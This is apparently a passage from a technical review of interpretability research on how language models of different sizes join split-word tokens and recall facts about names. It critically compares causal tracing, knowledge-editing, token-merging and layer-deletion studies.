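A model that assembles more words passes any fixed score sooner, even if it is no faster with any single word. A higher starting score has a similar effect, as when a larger model can guess more names from their last token. To correct for both, one can express the score S at a layer as a share of the distance from the starting score b to the highest score m:

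g = (S − b) / (m − b)

Jin and colleagues' results for Counterfact are a useful test. If one takes the first layer as the starting score and the score at 50% depth as the maximum, progress at 25% depth is

Llama-2-7B: (68.4 − 49.3) / (79.7 − 49.3) = 63%

Llama-2-13B: (76.3 − 48.6) / (81.2 − 48.6) = 85%

So the larger model is further along at the same relative depth on this task, as well as reaching a higher maximum. However, that depth again corresponds to ten layers in the larger model and eight in the smaller one, and the task involves much more than assembling names.

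Width can also distort the comparison. Pythia-6.9B has vectors four times as long as those of Pythia-410M, which gives a linear probe four times as many numbers to combine. Testing the probe on new examples guards against memorization, but the same information may still be easier to read from a longer vector. Some measures also grow with width. Henry, for example, compared the effect of removing a concept's direction with the effect of removing a random one. In a vector of length d, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any given direction, so removing it does less damage as models get wider. The ratio of the two effects roughly doubled whenever the width doubled, which Henry attributes to arithmetic and not to a difference in how the models represent concepts.

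Probes may also need more training examples in some models than in others. Henry estimated each direction twice, from separate halves of the 250 sentence pairs. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in seven of the models tested, but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. A trained classifier could still tell the two kinds of sentences apart very well in that model, so the concepts were present, but the simple average was a less reliable way of finding them. Anyone who used this method to compare Gemma-2-2B with a larger model could mistake a noisy estimate for weaker or later processing.

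A fairer comparison would take each word that two models of one family both recover from single characters and compare the first layer at which each model shows the word at its own characters. Yang and colleagues' method already produces the necessary data. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B would be a particularly good pair because both have 28 layers, so a difference in layer number would also be a difference in relative depth.

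## Tracing where names are put together

Causal tracing finds the layers at which a name starts to determine a model's answer to a factual question. Researchers have applied it and related methods to models with up to 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest model in the patching study. The layers they report show no consistent trend with model size. Most of these layers are where the model recalls facts about a name, which can be several layers after it has joined the name's tokens.

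### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal vectors on which a factual answer depends. Their main example is a prompt about the Space Needle that should end with "Seattle". The name consists of the tokens `The`, `Space`, `Need` and `le`. The method runs the model in three ways:

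1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the name's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one corrupted vector, at one position and layer, with the clean one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

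Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give numbers for this example. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. They express the effect of restoring a vector as a share of the lost probability:

effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, for instance, the effect would be 0.499 / 0.922 = 54%.

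Restoring `le` at the input should achieve little, because its vector contains nothing about `Space`. A few layers later, the clean vector at `le` also contains what attention has copied there from the other tokens. If restoring it then brings back "Seattle" while the rest of the name is still corrupted, that vector must contain enough to identify the Space Needle. In late layers the effect falls again, because attention has already copied information from the corrupted name to the end of the prompt. The rise of the curve therefore reflects the joining of the tokens, while the position of the peak also depends on when information from the name is copied to the end of the prompt.

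In GPT2-XL, Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts. Noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the vector at the name's last token in Layer 15, counted from zero, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the name's last token, the MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

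They also restored vectors while keeping the MLP outputs at the last token corrupted. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers still did. The early vectors evidently contained useful information about the name, but the model needed later MLPs to get from the name to the fact. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject.

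### Layers reported for GPT models

Meng and colleagues repeated the trace in GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B and two smaller GPT-2 models. All four showed an effect at the name's last token, with a large contribution from the MLPs, but the layer where it peaked differed between models.

In a follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of stored facts by editing several MLPs. For GPT-J, they edited the layers where freezing the MLPs had reduced the restoration effect the most. The table lists these layers, the layers they edited in GPT-NeoX, and the peaks for GPT2-XL, all numbered from zero.

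| Model | Total layers | What the layer number refers to | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | Peak when restoring whole vectors | 15 | 31% |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | Peak when restoring ten MLP outputs at a time (middle of the range) | 17 | 35% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | MLPs edited by MEMIT | 3–8 | 11–29% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | MLPs edited by MEMIT | 6–10 | 14–23% |

GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL and comes earlier by both layer number and relative depth. This is only weak evidence for an effect of size, because the two models also differ in position encoding. GPT-J was also much earlier than GPT2-XL in the patching of split words. If a model has to join a name before it can recall facts about it, joining the name at a later layer would also delay recall.

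Meng and colleagues noticed that attention in the first layers at the last token matters more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in the GPT-2 models. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to process the whole name in one or two layers because they cannot spread this over more. The patching results make position encoding a more likely reason, because OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B have the same number of layers but assemble words at very different depths. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX use RoPE, while the GPT-2 models use learned absolute position encoding.

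That makes GPT-J and GPT-NeoX the fairer pair to compare. The midpoint of the edited layers rises from 5.5 in GPT-J to 8 in GPT-NeoX, but its relative depth hardly changes (20% and 18%). The researchers chose which layers to edit, and the boundaries of these ranges are not sharp, so the similar depths may not mean that recall takes up a constant share of the network.

### Two-step questions in models up to 70 billion parameters

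In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared two model sizes in each of three families. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require a model to link the song to John Lennon and Lennon to Yoko Ono. Using Patchscopes, they inserted the vector at "Imagine" into another prompt and looked for the first layer whose vector made the model name John Lennon. The table gives this layer's average, with relative depth in brackets, for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

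| Model | Total layers | First layer, correct answers | First layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 (27.8%) | 9.1 (28.4%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 (19.3%) | 7.4 (18.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8.9 (27.8%) | 11.9 (37.2%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 27.1 (33.9%) | 29.2 (36.5%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (16.9%) | 4.9 (15.3%) |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 (13.9%) | 6.3 (17.5%) |

The larger Llama-2 model puts names together one or two layers earlier than the smaller one. In Pythia, the larger model does so slightly earlier on correct answers and later on wrong ones. In Llama-3, the larger model does so more than 17 layers later. Relative to the model's total depth, this is also later on correct answers but about the same on wrong ones. Testing only Llama-2 would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about model size from testing only Llama-3.

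The method should, if anything, favour deep models. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, so an 80-layer model gets two and a half times as many chances of success per vector as a 32-layer model. The average layer for Llama-3-70B was nevertheless much later. However, the averages leave out cases in which no layer worked, which make up between 25% (Pythia-6.9B) and 54% (Llama-3-8B) of correctly answered questions, so the models are not compared on the same questions.

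The results also provide little evidence about where the model joins tokens, because the vector has to represent John Lennon, and the model can identify him only by recalling who performed the song. If the song's title is a single token, the model has no tokens to join, and the whole delay comes from recall.

### More recent tracing studies

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the Space Needle prompt in models with the GPT-NeoX design, including Pythia-12B. Restoring a vector from the name in an early group of layers brought back much of the probability of "Seattle". The number of layers in this group grew roughly in proportion to the model's total number of layers.

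In the patching study, by contrast, two-token words needed the same three layers in Pythia models of every size. Both results could be right if joining tokens takes a fixed number of layers and recall takes a fixed share of the network. However, the tracing result is for one prompt, and it doesn't isolate the effect of depth because no other Pythia model is as wide as Pythia-12B. Also, restoring any one of the name's three tokens was enough in the early group, so the group's size doesn't show when the last token has received information from the others.

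Recall can also happen at different layers in models of equal depth. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports the first layer at which the answer to a factual question ranks highly among a model's predictions. For one-token answers, this was Layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and Layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. For the first token of longer answers, it was Layer 25 in both. So a five-layer difference between two models need not come from their size, and the length of the answer can make a larger difference.

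*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extended tracing to models that fill in missing tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. In all four models tested, the name's last token again had a strong effect in the early to middle layers, mainly through the MLPs. This is somewhat surprising because such models usually let each token attend in both directions, so a name's earlier tokens can also receive information from the later ones. The range "early to middle" is too broad for comparing models of different sizes.

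Idioms and compound nouns would be useful for such a comparison because a model can join their parts without recalling facts about a person or place. The idiom studies described earlier each report layers for a single small model. No published study appears to trace idioms or compound nouns across a series of model sizes.

### Joining a name and recalling facts about it

The main objection to using these results is that tracing measures when facts about a name become available, and the model may have joined the name's tokens well before that. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed how facts build up in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. At each layer, they took the 50 vocabulary items that best matched the vector at a name's last token and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share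 rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT2-XL and 11.5% in GPT-J when they matched the average of the name's input vectors instead.

They call this process enrichment, and it depends mostly on early MLPs. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last token reduced the share at Layer 40 of GPT2-XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The model may still need attention to join the name, because later layers can attend to the earlier tokens after those ten layers, so zeroing attention may only delay joining.

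Enrichment can take many layers, as it does for the name of the ice hockey player Mark Messier. In GPT2-XL, the best vocabulary matches include "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at Layer 25, and "hockey" and "NHL" at Layer 35. In GPT-J, they include "ice" at Layer 13, and "hockey" and "NHL" at Layer 17. Yet the patching study found that GPT2-XL had largely assembled four-token words by Layer 17 and GPT-J by Layer 5. Some of this gap arises because matching vectors to the vocabulary tends to detect information late, but a difference of ten layers or more is hard to explain that way alone.

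Llama-2-7B loses information about separate tokens, which Feucht and colleagues call token erasure, at roughly the same stage as enrichment. The loss may therefore indicate that the model has not only joined the tokens of a name but is also recalling what the name refers to.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate combining a name's tokens from looking up facts about the name in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers. In their account, the model first combines the tokens at the name's last position. Early MLPs then map the name to facts such as an athlete's sport, which a linear probe can read from the resulting vector. The team found no clean boundary between the two processes.

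The team also tested the broader idea that the early layers mainly process nearby text. They ran the model on passages from the Pile, both in full and cut to the last few tokens, and compared the two vectors at the final token. Before comparing them, they subtracted the average vector over all tokens so that a component common to every token would not inflate the similarity. If a layer used only nearby text, the vectors would be identical.

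With five tokens left, the vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually from Layer 0 to about Layer 10 and then levelled off. It was below 1 even in the early layers, so these layers also use some distant text. The team calls this a "soft specialisation".

The early layers draw specifically on the nearest tokens. When the team kept only the final token and a start marker, the similarity was much lower, even after the first layer. If early vectors were similar only because each layer changes the vector slightly, the similarity would have stayed high whatever text the team removed.

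The type of token mattered too. With ten tokens left, the vectors after the first layer were extremely similar for tokens made of letters (including word fragments but excluding a list of common words), less similar for common words, and least similar for punctuation. The team guesses that a fragment is of little use until the model has joined it to its neighbours, whereas the model can begin to relate a common word or a comma to distant text at once.

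This test supports the view that joining happens early, but the decline is too gradual to identify a single layer where it happens. The test has the advantage of not depending on any facts about names. It also needs no list of words, so it would be easy to repeat in every Pythia model. Doing so would show whether the decline stays at the same layer number or the same relative depth as models grow.

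### When the last token is not decisive

Tracing sometimes detects recall that doesn't require the whole name. Meng and colleagues found that GPT2-XL identifies the maker of Windows Media Player from the token "Windows", and that restoring the last word of the name makes little difference. The model also places Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters in Tokyo from "Mitsubishi". Here the model could recall the fact before joining the name, or without joining it at all. The answer must therefore depend on the whole name for a tracing peak to show the latest layer at which the model could have joined it.

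*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced 100 sentences about single-token subjects, whose names need no joining. In all the models tested, it found a larger effect than usual at the token right after the name. The proposed explanation is that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to gather facts, so it continues at the next token. If two models' tokenizers split a name differently, for example into one token and three, the effects may peak at different positions in the sentence, and comparing the models' layers at the name's last token would be misleading.

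In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues attributed the strong effect of attention in the earliest layers to "recognizing and chunking" the name, and the recall of facts to the MLPs. To check that attention is not important for recall, they froze its outputs at the last token in their corrupted state, and the restoration effects hardly changed. This result adds little support, because the name's other tokens are corrupted in these runs anyway, so attention has little useful information to bring from them. The division between early attention and later MLPs is still plausible, and it agrees with the patching results.

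### Why the best layer for editing is a poor guide

MEMIT and ROME, an earlier editing method that changes one MLP, both rely on tracing to choose layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, counted from one, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

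ROME also worked at nearly every layer tested, with an average success of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all others except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. If so, a successful edit is not evidence that the model normally recalls the fact in that layer, let alone that it joins the name there.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) chose MEMIT's layers by testing how well edits worked, and used Layers 2 to 4 for GPT-J instead of the original 3 to 8. This moves the midpoint from 5.5 to 3, a shift as large as the one between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX in the table. A change in the selection method can therefore produce the same difference as a threefold increase in model size, which undermines the comparison between the two models.

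Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model's vectors contain a fact, not where an edit can best change it. The peak in GPT2-XL therefore remains valid evidence about recall. However, they found that many facts in GPT-J had their strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 (all counted from one). An average peak thus depends on which facts researchers include. Larger models know more facts, probably including more obscure ones, so a sound comparison would trace the same facts in every model of a size series and report both the layer at which the effect first rises and the layer at which it peaks.

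## Forcing words into one vector and deleting layers

If a model has put a word together by a certain layer, later layers should be able to work with a single vector for that word. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested this by merging the vectors of a word's tokens partway through eight models and counting how many answers the models then got wrong. They conclude that models compose meaning across many layers and that larger models are more fragile. However, their figures don't support a general effect of size, and many of the errors may be a side effect of merging. An older experiment that deletes or swaps whole layers shows that the first layer is essential in models of every size, but it doesn't show how many layers a model needs to assemble a word.

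### Merging a word's tokens

Aljaafari and colleagues run the model normally up to a chosen layer, replace the vectors of each split word with one vector, and pass the shortened sequence to the next layer. They call this Constituent-Aware Pooling and use four ways of merging. Suppose a word has two tokens, with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2):

- The mean is (2, 3).
- The sum is (4, 6), which points in the same direction as the mean but is longer.
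- The maximum takes the larger number at each place, which gives (3, 4).
- The last-token rule keeps (3, 2) and discards the other vector.

The last-token rule is the most direct test of whether the last position represents the whole word, as it seems to in Llama-2-7B. The mean and the sum are less strict tests because they keep a contribution from every token, so later layers might still recover the word from the mixture.

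The researchers used WordNet, a dictionary database, to build three tasks for the models: naming the word that fits a definition, giving a synonym, and giving a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". Each question had one correct answer, which was a single token. The researchers merged tokens only in questions that the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy before merging was 100%. Before this selection, the models answered few questions correctly, with accuracy on definitions ranging from 7% (GPT2-Small) to 25% (Llama-3-8B).

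The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on definitions, without any extra training for the task.

| Model | Depth of the merge | Mean | Sum | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | First layer | 9.2 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| | 25% | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| | 75% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| | Last layer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2B | First layer | 23.5 | 23.8 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
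| | 25% | 16.2 | 19.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| | 75% | 31.0 | 24.7 | 52.4 | 62.7 |
| | Last layer | 10.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First layer | 12.3 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| | 25% | 8.6 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| | 75% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| | Last layer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | First layer | 25.0 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| | 25% | 5.9 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 94.6 |
| | 75% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 60.4 |
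| | Last layer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Llama-3-8B loses 25 points from averaging at the first layer but only 6 from averaging at about the eighth of its 32 layers. This is consistent with early assembly, although merging later also leaves fewer layers to disturb. Keeping only the last token at that depth still loses 95 points. Aljaafari and colleagues take such losses as evidence that the last token does not reliably carry the meaning of the whole. They write that keeping only the last token causes losses of more than 90% in early layers "across models", but GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-3B lose only 15 to 23 points.

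In Gemma-2B, averaging does more damage at 75% depth than at 25%. If the damage came only from words the model had not yet assembled, it should not increase with depth.

Aljaafari and colleagues explain the early losses with information theory. Training rewards a model for what its last layer predicts, and tokenizers leave little overlap in content between neighbouring tokens. In their view, these conditions favour models that keep tokens separate at first and combine them gradually. But a wrong answer after averaging doesn't show that the word was missing, because averaging mixes the last token's vector in equal parts with an earlier token's. This would lose information even if the last token already represented the whole word.

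### Are larger models more fragile?

The next table averages the losses on definitions over the four ways of merging, for the three families with more than one size.

| Model | First layer | 25% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 9.3 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT2-Large | 11.8 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.4 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.7 | 10.03 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8 | 13.55 | 5.1 |
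| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2 | 35.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8 | 31.6 | 18.7 |

The steady rise in the Qwen models at 25% depth best supports the claim. In Llama, however, the smaller model loses more at every depth, as Aljaafari and colleagues note. The two GPT-2 models hardly differ. Gemma-2B loses 52.6 points at 25% depth, more than any other model, though Llama-3-8B is several times larger. Aljaafari and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's large vocabulary, which they say divides text more finely, but a larger vocabulary normally leaves more words whole. They also list Gemma-2B with 32 layers when it has 18, so the relative depths reported for it may be wrong.

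The other tasks give no more support. When averaging is done at 75% depth, GPT2-Small loses 94 points on synonyms and GPT2-Large only 28. The Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lose 66, 22 and 70 points. A model's family and the task evidently matter more than its size.

Even the Qwen trend may partly reflect the choice of questions. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly, about 1,200 definitions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2,000 for Qwen2.5-3B. If the larger model only just got the additional ones right, a small disturbance would be enough to change those answers.

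To compare how early the models recover, one can calculate what share of the first-layer loss has gone by 25% depth. With averaging, this is

GPT2-Small: (4.44 − 2.74) / 4.44 = 38%

GPT2-Large: (9.15 − 4.94) / 9.15 = 46%

The share rises from 69% to 77% between the two Llama models but is 49%, 60% and 30% in Qwen, so there is no consistent trend. A quarter of the depth is three layers in GPT2-Small but nine in GPT2-Large. The detailed results also skip from the first layer to 25% depth, so they don't show whether a model assembles words in its second layer or its seventh.

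### What else merging disturbs

Merging shortens the sequence partway through the computation, which could disrupt information about token order. In an appendix, Aljaafari and colleagues write that they would expect this to affect GPT-2, which uses absolute positions, more than the models with RoPE. GPT-2 was not affected more, but they still consider positions a possible cause of some of the damage. In GPT-2 the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, while in a RoPE model merging a two-token word would bring the tokens on either side one step closer together. Such a small shift is unlikely to explain a loss of 95 points.

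The number of merged tokens suggests a more serious problem. On definitions, merging removes 3% of the tokens in GPT-2 and Qwen but 9–10% in Gemma and Llama. Llama's tokenizer doesn't seem to split many more words than Qwen's, since 14,991 of the answers in the definition test are single tokens for Llama and 14,927 for Qwen. Also, Llama-3-8B lost 99.97% of its answers under the last-token rule at the first layer, even though the rule shouldn't have affected definitions without split words.

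A possible explanation is the start marker that the Llama and Gemma tokenizers put before every text by default, which the GPT-2 and Qwen tokenizers don't. If the procedure merged this marker with the first word, it would remove one extra token per prompt, which is 7% of a 14-token prompt and about the size of the difference. The last-token rule would then delete the marker. Many models attend heavily to the first position, so deleting the marker could ruin almost every answer whether or not the model had assembled its words. This is a guess, but repeating the test without merging the marker would show whether it is right.

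Punctuation may cause a similar problem in the other two tasks, where the prompt puts the word in quotation marks. If merging attaches these marks to the word, it changes the prompt even when the word is a single token. On the synonym task, merging removes 27% of GPT-2's tokens, or about two in seven, which fits this explanation. Qwen's 9–12% fits it less well. Losses on this task are nearly total at first, with Llama-3-8B losing 99.9 points from averaging at the first layer and 83.5 at 25% depth.

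Aljaafari and colleagues also merged whole phrases, identified with a parser, which did far more damage. On definitions, averaging lowered GPT2-Large's score by 78 points at 25% depth and still by 24 points at the last layer. No later layers can use the phrases merged there, and the model's answer comes from the final position alone. The 24-point loss therefore presumably comes from merges that include the final token, which overwrite the vector that produces the answer.

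### The control experiments

Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls on models they had fine-tuned for the definition task. In the first, they rescaled the merged vectors to a normal length. This changed accuracy by less than 3 points in five of six conditions, so unusual length is probably not the main problem.

In the second, they merged random groups of tokens. At 25% depth, GPT2-Large's accuracy was 37% with random groups and 92% with merged words. The corresponding figures were 39% and 69% for Llama-3.2-3B, and 24% and 67% for Gemma-2B. They conclude that accuracy fell because the models are sensitive to linguistic structure, not because merged vectors are unnatural. But the result is better evidence that models treat words as units to some extent, because merging the tokens of one word lowers accuracy less than merging arbitrary tokens. Even that inference holds only if merging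 random groups removes about as many tokens as merging words does. Merging a word could also still do some harm.

The third control repeated the merged vector at each of the word's positions, which kept the sequence at its original length. Accuracy in GPT2-Large fell to 10%, which is hard to explain if only split words changed. Merging one two-token word shortens a 20-token prompt by 5%, so an average reduction of 3% implies that at least a third of such prompts had nothing to merge, and their answers should have stayed correct. The control probably altered other parts of the prompts as well, in which case its result is weak evidence about whether positions matter.

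### Vectors that a model would not normally produce

The worry about unnatural vectors applies to other interventions too, including patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common methods and found that all of them produce vectors outside the model's usual range. They give a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural vectors fill a circle of radius r. If a researcher takes the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, r), the result is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

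√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

so it lies outside the circle, even though both coordinates come from natural vectors. Averaging can't leave a filled circle, but it can produce an unnatural vector if the natural ones form separate clusters with empty space between them.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the vector is h + v, where v is the unnatural part, and the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't change the output. A departure is harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't use on ordinary text, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

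Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that a vector's distance from natural ones does not reliably identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The test prompts alone never activated these pathways, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural vector identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46, worse than chance. The AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on any task.

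The danger for patching may be limited in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but an optimizer had searched for a direction that would change the answer, which ordinary patching doesn't do. However, these checks can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

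The main risk in the merging experiment is that a model fails even though it had assembled the word, so successes are more informative than failures. Llama-3-8B kept 94% of its answers after averaging at 25% depth, so its later layers can mostly work without a separate vector for each token, though some of those prompts may have contained no split words.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models usually kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, but deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model.

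Lad and colleagues combined these results with further measurements, some of them on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed that language models work in four stages. The first is detokenization. In the second, the model builds features such as a word's meaning in context. In the third, it turns these features into candidates for the next token, and in the fourth it removes unlikely candidates. This account gave the detokenization hypothesis its name.

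Their evidence for the first stage comes mostly from attention. Attention goes mainly to nearby tokens in early layers and gradually spreads out in later layers. They also found an attention head in Layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B that helps join tokens into words. In four-token words such as "shenanigans", the last token attends most strongly to the first. The head shows no such pattern when the last four tokens don't form a word.

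Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the token table that converts its entries into the form the rest of the network uses. Deleting this layer therefore harms whole words as well as split ones, so its importance is not in itself evidence of word assembly. But they go too far in saying that the first layer depends only on the current token, because *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found that GPT-2's first layer already links tokens of the same word.

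The 2024 version also reported that models with more layers tolerate deletion better, a claim that no longer appears in the abstract of the 2025 revision. Deeper models should have some advantage, because one layer is 8.3% of GPT2-Small's layers but only 2.1% of GPT2-XL's. Greater tolerance doesn't imply that a model assembles words sooner.

### How long is the first stage?

Lad and colleagues plot many of their results by relative depth. In every model, the severe damage at the start comes from deleting a single layer, which makes up a smaller share of a deeper network. But if that layer mainly converts table entries, its share of the network doesn't measure how long detokenization lasts.

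Later changes seem to happen at the same relative depth across models. Neurons that promote particular next tokens begin to appear around the middle of the network. Lad and colleagues compared GPT2-XL with Pythia-1.4B, which is about the same size but has half as many layers, and both changed their behaviour about halfway through. They interpret this as the boundary between the second and third stages, so the comparison doesn't show where the first stage ends.

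The attention curves don't show this either, because they decline gradually and average over all tokens, most of which are not the end of a split word. Lad and colleagues call the stage boundaries approximate and say that one layer may serve several stages. Deleting layers can't show it, because other layers may compensate for the loss of one that normally helps to assemble words.

Busigin and Pinter's later patching results support an early assembly stage but not a common length for it. In their 2025 revision, Lad and colleagues extended the four-stage account to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, but not to models above 6.9 billion parameters. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes similar later stages in models that make predictions from tables of data. This suggests the later part of the account may apply beyond language, but the paper provides no evidence about how models join the pieces of a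 word.

A more direct test would be to delete each layer in turn and compare how much predictions worsen right after split words with how much they worsen right after whole words. The layers whose deletion worsens predictions more after split words would be the ones that matter for assembly. The test would be easy to run on every model in the Pythia series.

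## Reasons to expect size to matter, and what each predicts

Three accounts of how size should affect word assembly predict different results. In the capacity account, a larger model has wider layers that each do more work, so it needs fewer of them to assemble a word. In the floor account, joining tokens takes the same few steps in any model. In the stretching account, a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. In the patching study, Pythia fits the floor account, OPT fits the stretching account, GPT-2 falls between the two, and no series fits the capacity account.

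### Capacity

A wider model has more MLP neurons in each layer and usually more attention heads. If a word corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, a wider layer has room for more words. The capacity account also assumes that small models need several layers because no single layer has room for all the words they have learned. Wider models should then need fewer layers to assemble words. The layer number at which they finish should fall as width grows, and its relative depth should fall even faster if the larger model also has more layers.

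The added premise is doubtful. A model that is short of capacity might spread its words over several layers, but it might instead fail to learn the rarer ones. In that case, extra width would let the model assemble more words without changing the layer at which it does so. This may be why Gemma-2-9B recovered more words from single characters than Gemma-2-2B did.

### Floor

Joining two tokens takes at least one attention read and one MLP step, and small models do this within a few layers. A larger model would gain little from using more layers, since later layers can use the word only once it is assembled. Assembly should therefore finish at the same layer number in models of every size, which would be a smaller fraction of the total depth in models with more layers.

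Most models use more layers to join tokens than the strict minimum. Counting from zero, a model could in principle join two tokens in Layer 0, or in Layer 1 if its attention and MLP run in parallel. GPT-J has the parallel design and reaches its 80% depth at Layer 1. The Pythia models have the same design but don't reach theirs until Layer 3, so the larger ones could have improved on the smaller ones by two layers but did not.

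All three Pythia models finish at Layer 3, which a minimum number of steps can't explain. This result supports a looser version of the account, in which models of one family learn the same short procedure regardless of size.

### Stretching

Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so a deep model can reach a given vector through many small additions where a shallow model makes a few large ones. Suppose that assembly requires a total change of 1 and that each layer of an L-layer model contributes c/L. The model then completes 80% of the change after

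n = 0.8 L / c

layers. The layer number n grows in proportion to L, while the relative depth n/L stays fixed. If each layer instead contributes c whatever the depth of the model, then n = 0.8/c, which is the pattern the floor account predicts. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether the additions that assemble a word get smaller as models get deeper. Width plays no part in the stretching account, so widening a model without adding layers should change nothing.

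### The predictions and the measurements

Each row of the table compares a smaller model with a larger one. The last four columns give each account's prediction of the larger model's 80% depth for words of two, three and four tokens, and the depths Busigin and Pinter measured. The stretching prediction multiplies the smaller model's depths by the ratio of the layer counts.

| Models compared | Width | Layers | Capacity | Floor | Stretching | Measured |
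|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and 1B | 1,024 to 2,048 | 24 to 16 | Below 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3.3, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |
| Pythia-1B and 6.9B | 2,048 to 4,096 | 16 to 32 | Below 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 6, 10, 12 | 3, 5, 6 |
| OPT-1.3B and 6.7B | 2,048 to 4,096 | 24 to 32 | Below 7, 10, 11 | 7, 10, 11 | 9.3, 13.3, 14.7 | 10, 13, 14 |
| GPT2-Large and XL | 1,280 to 1,600 | 36 to 48 | Below 7, 13, 15 | 7, 13, 15 | 9.3, 17.3, 20 | 7, 14, 17 |

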